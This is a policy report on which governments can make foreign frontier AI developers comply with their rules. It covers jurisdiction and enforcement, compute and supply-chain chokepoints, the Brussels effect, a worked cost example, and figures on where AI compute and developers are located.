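# Which governments can regulate frontier AI developers directly

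## What it means for a government to have direct leverage over an AI developer

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most are headquartered in the United States or China, but people in nearly every country use their models. Governments elsewhere face a product that a foreign company builds under foreign law. Some may be able to make the company change the product, while others can only decide how their own banks, schools and ministries use it.

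A government has direct leverage over an AI developer if it can make the developer change how it builds, tests, releases or withdraws a model, backed by a consequence the developer cannot easily avoid. A request that a company grants out of goodwill does not count, and neither does a heavy penalty that it can escape by closing a small office. A developer's host government, meaning the government of the country or US state where it has its headquarters, starts with an advantage. Other governments' leverage depends largely on which stages of the model's life cycle take place within their reach.

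### From the training run to the user

Developers collect and filter text, images and other examples from across the internet, then "pre-train" a model on them so that it gradually learns patterns. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. These chips and the data centres that house them are usually called compute, which some developers own and others rent. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

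The developer then post-trains the model, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternates this with tests until the results meet its specification. Safety tests at this stage check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, but performance in tests before release does not reliably predict behaviour in the world. Next, the developer builds the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, filters, web access and other software to models such as GPT-5. Other companies build products on the same model, so people using a customer service chatbot may never have heard of the company that made the underlying model.

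How much a government can change by putting pressure on a developer depends heavily on how the model reaches those companies. Most often, the developer keeps the model on servers it owns or rents and lets customers send requests over the internet. It can then update the model, restrict it or switch it off, for everyone or for one country. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough compute can run a copy. Users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall the copies, so a government gains very little by persuading the developer to withdraw the model after release.

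Developers also use models internally, sometimes before any customer has access to them, and outsiders know little about this use. A government whose only leverage over a developer is access to the country's market has no sales to block at that stage.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law separates the authority to make a rule from the authority to compel compliance, and it limits the first far less. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, from Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that a state may make law for people or conduct with which it has a "genuine connection". This includes conduct on its territory, conduct abroad by its own nationals, including companies, and conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The United States, for example, applies its competition law to foreign cartels because of their domestic effects, and applies its ban on bribing foreign officials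 to American companies wherever they operate. Customary international law does not rank such claims to authority, so several governments can validly regulate the same model at once. Domestic law often sets tighter limits. US courts, for instance, presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

Enforcement is mostly territorial. Police, inspectors and bailiffs may act in their own state but need another state's help elsewhere. Suppose Brazil's Congress required every developer whose models affect Brazilians to submit them for testing. The models' effects in Brazil might well justify such a law. But if an American developer had no staff, office or money in Brazil, the Brazilian authorities would need an American court's help to enforce it, or would have to threaten something else the developer values.

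A government can also claim authority over a data centre without controlling it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that three governments may claim authority over one facility: those of the country where it stands, the country where its operator is headquartered, and the country whose residents' data it stores. Whether any of these claims amounts to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

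### Rules on models, uses and effects

A model-level rule is a legal duty on the company that builds a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it. A use-level rule binds those who deploy, buy, carry or use an AI system. Two American state bills, neither of which became law, illustrate the difference. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Texas's HB 1709 would have regulated uses, requiring anyone whose AI system materially affected a person's access to a loan, a job or insurance to write a risk plan and an impact assessment, with an exemption for small businesses.

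In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object to both training-compute thresholds and rules on use. A compute threshold misses small models that perform well because they spend longer working on each answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding. Rules on use come too late for faults that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, which customers can rarely detect or repair. They also burden a much wider set of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate a company once its annual spending on AI research and development reaches a threshold, such as $1 billion. That may well be the better trigger, but it doesn't help a government that has no leverage over the company, because the duty still falls on the developer.

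States can also apply their existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products to people and firms on their territory, which requires neither an AI law nor the developer's consent. A prosecutor can charge someone who used a chatbot to write scam letters. A regulator can fine an employer whose screening software rejects women, or order a shop to stop selling a dangerous talking toy.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces the limits of this route to the older laws it relies on. A financial supervisor can regulate only the institutions it licenses. Its reporting rules cover only the events they were written for, so a model failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported. Some problems also start with the developer. For example, whether a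 model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear in any country where people use it.

Acting on effects is often enough for biased lending or ordinary fraud, but it is a poor defence where one misuse could be catastrophic. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons: a single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute and is hard to find, thieves may steal the weights, and a harmful output, such as a pathogen design, can spread far from where it was generated.

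Rules on how AI is used can still put pressure on developers. A bank that is held responsible for its chatbot's mistakes will ask the developer for a better chatbot. But the developer can refuse and lose the sale, so this pressure becomes direct leverage only when the lost sales would hurt its business.

### What a government can threaten to take away

A government's most obvious leverage is over the company's own people and assets. If the developer's staff, offices, bank accounts and intellectual property are inside its borders, the government can collect fines, search premises, seek a court order against a release or prosecute executives. It could also require a licence to train a model. Host governments hold most of this power, and the US government used it in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A country where the developer has only a sales office can seize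 much less.

Compute is the second source of leverage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists several reasons it is practical to regulate: large clusters are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, few companies supply them, and whoever possesses a chip can prevent others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. A government could therefore order a data centre to report on a developer, limit what the developer runs there or cut off its access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI firms, but acknowledges that oversight is harder when a developer runs its own data centres or has an exclusive partnership with one large provider.

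A government's direct leverage depends only partly on where data centres are located. In a dataset of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 48% by investment value. The figure is rough. It comes from public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and more than half the projects had no identifiable operator. Even so, it suggests that a country can pay for a data centre on its own soil while the US government has legal authority over the company running it.

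A government can also restrict a developer's access to local customers by blocking its app or barring public agencies or licensed firms from buying its service. It can also fine the developer based on its local revenue. Cutting off access reduces the developer's revenue but also leaves the country without the model, so the threat is stronger when the market is large and good substitutes are available. The threat is weak against an open-weight model because residents can run their own copies.

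The last source of leverage is the supply chain. Some stages of chipmaking, called chokepoints, have so few suppliers that a government controlling one of them can hold up everyone downstream. Governments usually do this through export controls, which require a licence before an item, technology or service goes to a foreign country or person. A supplier's government could refuse the licence, or grant it on condition that the eventual user of the chips meets some safety requirement. Refusal affects future supply, but chips already in a developer's data centre keep working.

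### One model and five governments

Suppose an American company trains a model in the United States on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, then serves it to a bank in Brazil from a data centre in Norway. The Norwegian link is realistic, since Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* that OpenAI is a customer of the data centre Nscale is building in Narvik, in northern Norway, where contractors are due to finish three buildings with 100 megawatts of capacity in 2027.

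The United States could directly order the developer to run more tests, delay the release, or withdraw the model in Norway and Brazil as well as at home, since international law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad. Whether American statutes give any official that power is a separate question.

Taiwan's authorities have no comparable hold on the developer. They could address the chipmaker, almost certainly TSMC, which manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and forbid it to supply this customer. The Dutch government stands one step further back. It could stop ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC relies, from shipping more of them to Taiwan. Either order would need a basis in domestic law. Both would threaten the developer's next models while the bank in Brazil went on using the present one. (The power to restrict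 or withdraw a model under the EU AI Act belongs to the EU's AI Office, and concerns models on the European market.)

Norway can act on a model while it is running, through the data centre that hosts it. Under the Electronic Communications Act, a data-centre operator must register before opening, and the ministry may order it to restrict use of its services for reasons of national security or "other important societal interests". Since 1 July 2026, the operator has also needed a representative physically in Norway who can answer the authorities (law firm CMS, *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation*, 2026). The operator must keep an up-to-date list of customers and, under set conditions, disclose their details to the police and security services.

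Electricity gives the government only limited leverage. Another change that took effect the same day allows it to move a customer up the grid queue on security grounds, but not to take away capacity that someone else already uses. Norway also cannot yet rely on the EU's rules for powerful models, because the AI Act is not yet part of Norwegian law, according to Nkom's *Internet in Norway 2026* (2026). The ministry could thus make one building stop serving the model, but the developer could continue from Sweden or Texas if it had spare servers there.

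Brazil's most direct leverage over the developer is through its regulation of the bank. The Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution CMN 4,893 of February 26, 2021* (2021) covers applications that an outside provider runs over the internet on its own computers, which appears to include a model of this kind. If the service is important enough to count as "relevant", the bank must notify the central bank of the contract and remains responsible for the service's security and legality. Because the servers are abroad, the central bank and the foreign supervisor must have an information-sharing agreement; otherwise the bank must request authorisation 60 days ahead. The contract must give the central bank access to documents and data about the service. If the bank does not meet these requirements, the central bank may restrict or reject the arrangement at any time. The National Monetary Council added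 cybersecurity requirements to the resolution in December 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil BCB and CMN establish additional cyber security requirements* (2025).

Because of these powers, the developer would have to accept some unwelcome contract terms to keep the customer, but it would not have to retrain the model or delay the next one. If the developer had published the weights, the bank could run the model on its own machines in São Paulo without the Norwegian data centre, and even the US government could not recall that copy.

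### Which countries count as middle powers

Middle powers here are jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets, suppliers or rule-makers. They include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Norway, Brazil and the European Union.

International relations scholars disagree about how to define the term. Some classify states by military and material capability, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how their diplomats describe them. In writing on AI, AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) uses the term for advanced economies with some niche or source of leverage, and offers the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. That shorthand would leave out Taiwan and Norway. Schwab and colleagues reject a test of economic advancement because it would also exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting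 some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. They instead classify jurisdictions by whether any company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. By published estimates, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere had not done so by the end of July 2026.

This report's definition is close to that of Schwab and colleagues, but they add that a jurisdiction without a frontier developer "cannot regulate at the point of model creation". That makes a contested conclusion part of the definition. It also fits poorly with their own sample, which includes the European Union and South Korea, which both impose legal duties on model developers. Whether a foreign developer has to obey such duties is an empirical question.

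## Theories of when a government can make a foreign company comply

Governments made demands of foreign websites, carmakers and banks long before they had to deal with foreign AI developers. Some of those companies complied and others didn't. Scholars explain the difference mainly by what the company could lose, such as property in the country, customers there, or access to something that only a few suppliers provide.

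### People and property within reach

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that a government can act on whatever a foreign company has or needs inside the country, including the internet providers and payment firms it relies on. They were responding to a common belief in the 1990s that the internet had put companies beyond the reach of national law.

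The best-known example in these theories is a case against Yahoo. In 2000 a French court ordered the company to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo argued that it could not tell where its visitors were, and that a French court had no authority over servers in the United States. But technical experts told the court that Yahoo could locate most of its French visitors, and the company had a French subsidiary whose assets the court could reach. In early 2001 Yahoo banned the items from its auctions everywhere, but denied that the ruling was the reason.

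On this theory, the value of a foreign company's local assets limits a government's power over it. The government can enforce rules within its own territory, such as duties on local customers, fines smaller than the value of those assets, and orders to internet providers to block a service, but it has little control over a training run abroad, such as one in Texas.

### Comply, evade or leave

A company can also respond to a rule by moving. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), describe the interaction between government and company as a three-step game. First, a government regulates conduct inside its borders. The company then complies, withdraws from the country, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with looser rules while still serving the same customers. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct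 abroad.

A company can evade a country's rules much more easily when it delivers its product over the internet than when it depends on a factory or other large asset in the country. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. Only the scanning could have made it liable under EU copyright law, so it avoided liability by scanning elsewhere. AI developers can similarly choose where to train their models. The EU's AI Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers therefore have a reason to train there.

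If a government applies a rule to anyone who sells a model in the country, a company can't avoid the rule by moving its training run abroad. It has to comply or leave the market. Lancieri and colleagues think outright evasion is fairly rare partly because companies expect governments to extend their laws in this way. But this only works if the government can punish sellers who ignore the rule.

Companies can also try to change the rules. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and gained well-paid jobs while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Lancieri and colleagues count this as a form of regulatory capture, because the company shares its gains with a government that regulates it lightly. AI companies can also warn each government that strict rules will give a rival the lead. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto of California's SB 1047 to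 this kind of pressure.

The game applies to every kind of rule, but it predicts little without estimates of what the customers are worth to the company and what compliance would cost.

### The Brussels effect

When a company finds it cheaper to follow one large market's rules everywhere than to run separate versions of its business, those rules spread without a treaty. The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's institutions, and set out five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and a shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014).

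The government's market must be large relative to the company's sales elsewhere. Japanese and Korean carmakers sold many cars in Europe and adapted to EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals, but the rules had almost no effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually none there. The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to fine companies or exclude them. Finally, it must want strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too.

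The target of a regulation must be inelastic, meaning that it cannot move out of the regulator's jurisdiction. European consumers will not leave Europe to buy a different toy, but a bank can book its trades in another financial centre. By this test, a rule about models sold to Europeans is much harder to escape than a rule about laboratories located in Europe.

Finally, the company's conduct or production must be non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot sensibly keep different standards for different markets. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives three reasons for this. The first is legal. Two companies cannot merge in America but remain separate in Europe, so the strictest merger authority decides for everyone. The second is technical, as when a company may be unable to separate European users' data from the rest. The third is economic,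 as when a company may be able to make two versions but would lose too much in economies of scale. Some companies also fear for their reputation if customers elsewhere learn that Europeans get something safer.

Bradford stresses that the first four conditions only enable a government to regulate foreign companies that sell in its market, and that the fifth makes the rule spread to other countries. A government can therefore have direct leverage without a Brussels effect. If it wants a filter on the service its residents use, it doesn't need the company to add one in other countries, but a change to the one model that everyone uses must be made worldwide or not at all.

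Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the draft AI Act. They split the company's choice in two: whether to stay in the EU, and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU version elsewhere. It will sell one version everywhere if

*R₁ − v₁ > R₂ − v₂ − f − d*

Here *R₁* is the revenue outside the EU from the EU-compliant version, and *v₁* is the running cost of compliance there, such as extra staff to oversee the system. *R₂* and *v₂* are the equivalents for a separate version that ignores EU rules. The fixed cost of making that version meet other countries' rules is *f*, and *d* is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of meeting EU rules is on neither side because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe.

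The cost of duplication depends on how early in development the two versions must split, a step Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. Tesla forked late when it used a software update to reduce Autopilot's driving features only in Europe. A notice telling users they are talking to a chatbot is also a late fork, because a website can limit the notice to visitors with European internet addresses. A rule on training data forces an early fork, because the developer may have to train a second model. When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, GPT-3, a leading model from 2020, had cost an estimated $4.6 million to train. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes a second model for one region much less attractive.

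"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" concludes that parts of the EU's draft AI Act would probably spread to other countries, especially the rules on medical devices and on software that hires or manages workers. It predicts less spread for the rules on credit scoring and government uses, where products already differ by country. The draft did not yet regulate general-purpose models as such, but the paper considers spread likely in some cases for these models too, depending on whether compliance required changes early in training and on how large the market for regulated uses became. It estimates the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more. A developer that left the EU would therefore give up a lot of revenue but keep most of its sales.

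Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the Brussels effect will appear in AI. Apple adopted the EU's standard USB-C charger for iPhones worldwide, but no other government cared much about the connector it replaced. Governments do care about leading in AI, and increasingly treat it as a matter of national security, so they expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation. Under Bradford's theory, however, rules can converge even when great powers disagree, because a lax government merely permits what a strict one forbids, and a company can obey both by following the stricter rule. This reasoning holds for chemicals and privacy notices, but fails if the host government forbids the developer to follow the foreign rule or punishes it for doing so. Siegmann and Anderljung exclude this possibility because they assume, as a simplification, that a product that complies with EU law complies with every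 other country's.

### Whether developers can split compliance by market

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns divisibility, or whether a company can comply with a rule in one market without applying it everywhere. Schwab and colleagues set out the two main positions. Christoph (2026) argues that privacy law is a misleading precedent. The EU's data protection regulation made companies rebuild their systems for collecting and storing data, after which running a weaker system elsewhere saved them nothing. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the minimum. Producing two sets of documents costs little compared with developing the model.

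Iradukunda (2025) concludes the opposite about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that developers who sign it will follow it worldwide. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

The two positions differ less than they appear to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because a duty to reduce their risks may eventually require changes to the model, and the EU could influence those changes if it specified its rules early enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about which measures change the model. The term "model-level" can mislead here, because a developer may be able to comply with a legal duty by acting in only one region.

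Release dates are the easiest to vary by country. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is also easy to vary, because it runs on top of the model and the developer can switch it on by country. Safety tests are harder to confine to one country. Once a developer has tested a model for knowledge of biological weapons, it saves no work by skipping the test for Americans, although it may still release the model to them before the results are in. Protecting the weights from theft in only one region makes little sense, because a thief needs only one copy. Removing hazardous material from the training data changes the model for everyone, unless the developer trains a second model.

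Iradukunda's argument is strongest for rules about security and training, and Christoph's for rules about documents, filters and dates. Neither author shows that a developer will accept a rule it can't meet by making a local version. The developer may prefer to leave the market.

### A worked example

Suppose a foreign developer makes $2 billion a year in profit in one country. When that country adopts a new rule, the developer can comply only there, comply everywhere, or leave and lose that profit. If it expects strict enforcement, it will take the cheapest option.

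| Rule | Comply there only | Comply everywhere | Leave | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety paperwork | $50m | More than $50m | $2bn | Comply there only |
| Delay before release | $300m | $5bn | $2bn | Launch late there |
| Change to training | No local version | $3bn | $2bn | Leave |
| Change to training, demanded by several countries together | No local version | $3bn | $8bn | Comply everywhere |

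The government easily gets the paperwork it requires. The developer also delays its launch in that country but launches on time everywhere else, so residents wait longer for a model that is already in use abroad. If the rule was meant to ensure that safety tests were finished before anyone could misuse the model, it has failed even though the company has obeyed it.

The company leaves the market under the training rule because complying costs $1 billion more than the market is worth. If the same $3 billion paid for a change that lasted several years, the developer would do better to stay, but developers replace their models often and may have to pay again. When countries with a combined $8 billion in profit demand the same change, complying everywhere costs less than leaving those countries. Shared demands don't make every rule global, though. If four equal markets each imposed the release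 delay, launching late in all four would cost $1.2 billion, far less than the $5 billion cost of delaying worldwide.

Strict enforcement is a large assumption. A developer could also keep selling and ignore the rule. Suppose that if the government enforces the rule, the developer loses its $2 billion in profit and pays a $1 billion fine. If the probability of enforcement is *p*, the expected cost of ignoring the rule is *p* × $3 billion. At 5% that is $150 million, so the developer files the paperwork but ignores both the delay and the training rule. At 50% it accepts the delay as well. It leaves the market over the training rule only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above two in three. With the $8 billion profit pool and the same fine, it retrains the model if it thinks the chance is above one in three.

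Enforcement can be slow. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, which found that 98% of major data protection cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. Several large technology companies have their European headquarters there. The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, believes that technology rules used to reach across borders because few politicians abroad paid attention to them. That is no longer true of AI, and he considers enforcement of the AI Act against frontier developers politically fragile.

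The host government can change this calculation in two ways. It might punish the developer for complying, for example by cancelling $6 billion in contracts if the developer retrains its model to meet foreign rules. Complying with the pooled rule would then cost $9 billion, so the developer would abandon the $8 billion market. Or it might punish the regulating country with tariffs, which would leave the developer's costs unchanged but make the regulator less willing to act.

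The regulating country also loses if the developer withdraws its service. Suppose its residents and businesses get $10 billion of value from the service beyond what they pay, and would get $7 billion from the best substitute. The developer's exit then costs them $3 billion. If tariffs cost another $4 billion, the government should enforce the rule only if keeping the unmodified model off its market is worth more than $7 billion. It may well be worth less, because the model remains on sale elsewhere, and an epidemic that someone started with its help would cross the border anyway. A developer that realizes this will lower its estimate of *p*.

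Good substitutes for a developer's models help the government only if they would stay available under the same rule. They wouldn't if every leading developer found the rule too expensive and left the market.

### Control over network hubs

A government with a small domestic market may still control something that other countries need. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that large networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about others from what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

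American sanctions on Iran show that a government can put pressure on foreign companies even when no property or customers in its own country are involved. After the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it threatened penalties against foreign companies, including some with no presence in the United States. The threat mattered because those companies depended on a financial network in which the United States is central.

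A state needs both authority over a hub and domestic institutions that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with the messaging systems that banks use to arrange payments. In banking, the United States and its allies can demand information and exclude a country, as long as they agree among themselves. On the internet, the United States can demand information from the companies at the centre, but it lacks domestic institutions that would let it order them to cut off other states. American power and market size were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the network and the law.

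Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman dispute, held that dependence is usually mutual and that one-sided advantages shrink as new connections bypass a hub. The disagreement is partly about time. A chokepoint can be decisive for years, but each use gives its targets a reason to build a way around it, and it can lose its value once they have.

Applied to AI, the theory favours host governments most. Frontier developers and the largest cloud companies are hubs that foreign banks, ministries and software firms depend on, so the government with authority over these companies could monitor those users or cut them off. For middle powers, the most promising hubs are in the chip supply chain, where governments already use export controls.

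Control over a hub, such as the supply of chips, suits rules that require information or a yes-or-no decision. A government can refuse to supply chips to a developer that won't say what it is training. Using chip exports to control how the developer tests for deception is much harder, because the government would have to write the standard, check compliance and be prepared to stop a valuable export over a failed test.

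### Why compute seems governable

The case for governing AI through compute is that chips are physical objects that only one owner can hold, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model without preventing others from using them. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, this makes compute detectable, excludable (its holder can deny it to others) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is also concentrated.

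These properties could help a government see who is training what, steer compute towards some developers or uses, and enforce prohibitions. The paper's proposals range from reports on large training runs and an international register of chips to hardware that would need several parties' consent to start a risky run. Some are close to existing practice, but others need basic research, and the contributors disagree about which would be desirable.

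Cloud providers could help a government enforce some of its rules on a foreign AI developer. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that providers can probably already verify who a customer is, whether a job is large-scale training, and how much compute it has used. But without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot confirm what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Compute is therefore suited to enforcing rules with a threshold, duties to register or report, and orders to stop. To judge the quality of a developer's safety work, a regulator will need another way to get information from the company.

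*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes several limits of compute controls. Better algorithms and chips reduce the resources needed for a given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Some specialised models may be dangerous while using little compute from the start. Controls also encourage smuggling, evasion and rival supply chains. Close monitoring could expose personal data and commercial secrets, and whoever controls the chips may gain too much power. The paper recommends excluding small-scale computing and using compute controls only where the risk justifies acting before any harm occurs. Lancieri and colleagues expect chip shortages to ease while good training data stays scarce, which would move the bottleneck to data, a resource that is much easier to copy.

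There are also legal and diplomatic obstacles. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) predicts that companies will resist monitoring devices built into chips, as Apple resisted the FBI's 2016 demand for access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Other governments may suspect the motives of whichever government leads. France's AI Commission complained that President Biden's order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing foreign developers. An international inspectorate would also take time to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded about 11 years after the first American proposals in 1946. If only some countries take part in the meantime, developers can move their training to the others.

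Even if all these problems were solved, the four properties would only show that someone can govern compute. A country with no large data centres and no place in the supply chain gains nothing from chips being easy to count.

### What theory cannot settle without data

The worked example depends on numbers that developers rarely publish. Revenue in a country is only a rough guide to what the country is worth to a company. A developer may stay in a market at a loss because it expects growth there, or leave a profitable one because its engineers' time is worth more elsewhere. The cost of a local version is just as uncertain, and companies lobbying against a rule have an incentive to exaggerate it.

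Companies' actions are better evidence than their threats, but actions can be hard to interpret, as Yahoo's denial shows. A developer that adopts a safety measure after a government demands it may have already planned to do so, and a late launch may be due to a shortage of servers. A withdrawal suggests that one company, at one time, thought a rule cost more than the market was worth. It doesn't show what a government with a larger market could have obtained, or whether the company would have returned if the government had kept the rule in place.

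Successful intimidation is even harder to observe, because if a government drops a proposal for fear of tariffs or losing a service, there is no order, fine or departure to study. The clearest evidence of direct leverage would be a case in which a developer first refused to comply, the government imposed or credibly threatened a penalty, and the developer then changed its model or release plans in a way outsiders could check.

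## Where the developers, computing power, suppliers and customers are

Whether a government can impose such a penalty depends first on which developers, chips, suppliers and customers it can reach. Researchers have counted many of these, though they have counted customers less well. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that builds public databases from customs records, company accounts, satellite images and press reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Federal Reserve (2026) and Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* all draw on these databases, so agreement among them does not independently confirm the figures.

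### Counting developers

A common way to identify frontier developers is by the number of computing operations used to train their largest model. AI laws repeatedly use two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The lower threshold no longer separates the leaders from the companies behind them, since a model that is now several generations old exceeds it.

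xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. There will be fewer developers than models, because one company may release several.

The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train the notable models in Epoch's database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg with data up to August 2026. Because the chart adds up computing operations, a few very large training runs outweigh dozens of smaller models from other countries.

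Lists of companies show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers, all American or American-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading Chinese firms. Neither list has a compute threshold for inclusion, so the total of eleven is only a rough count.

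Developers often keep their training compute secret, so public estimates of it can be well out of date. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and a regulator that relied on public estimates could easily miss it.

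### Google DeepMind, Mistral and Cohere

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google, an American company, so statisticians have to decide where to count its models. Our World in Data assigns each system to the country of its primary organisation, whereas Poleg divides a multinational model's compute equally between the countries involved.

Neither method measures which government could stop a release. British authorities can inspect the London offices and take the company to court there. The US government has authority over the parent company. Google DeepMind presumably uses the parent company's compute for most of its work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google could also move a training run or a release decision to California. It therefore makes sense to count the United States as the host government, though Britain has authority over far more of the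 company than a country with only a sales office does.

France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are below the threshold of 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues use, but this may not last. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a developer that trains a model with 10^26 operations is only about a year behind one that uses 5 × 10^26. Mistral could cross the threshold next year while falling further behind the leaders. France would then host a frontier developer by the 10^26 definition, but not by one that requires a model at or near the highest level of capability.

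The French government has a host government's powers over Mistral, but these don't extend to OpenAI or Anthropic. If an American developer left France, Mistral could offer French customers a substitute, provided its models were good enough. This might strengthen France's position against the American developers.

### Compute by location

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The estimate combines customs records with data on domestic production. Most chips appear in customs records because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

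The American share of computing power is still rising. The United States accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese press report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but a much smaller share of computing power because many of its chips are weaker.

| What Epoch AI measured | United States | China | Other countries |
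|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location, acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Large clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Part of the other 29% | Part of the other 29% |

Comparing the first two rows gives a rough idea of the error in these estimates. For the May 2025 figures, Epoch AI counted individual clusters instead of tracing shipments, and its estimate for China was 1.5 times the one based on shipments. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems, and it left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information. Other estimates of the American share range from 50% to 75%, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The United States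 leads by a wide margin on all these figures, but China's share is much less certain.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about how much computing power China has. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. The evidence includes interviews, contracts and photographs of chips on sale in China, and Epoch AI warns that some chips may be counted twice because they appear in reports from both ends of the trade.

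Malaysia's trade with China shows how hard it can be to locate chips. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some of the compute that statistics place in Malaysia may therefore be in China, where Malaysian inspectors have no authority.

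### Compute by owner and user

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The total American share must be higher, because SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave also own large numbers of chips. Epoch AI based these figures on chipmakers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and ran simulations to allow for errors in the total number of chips and each buyer's share. Its Chinese figures exclude smuggled chips.

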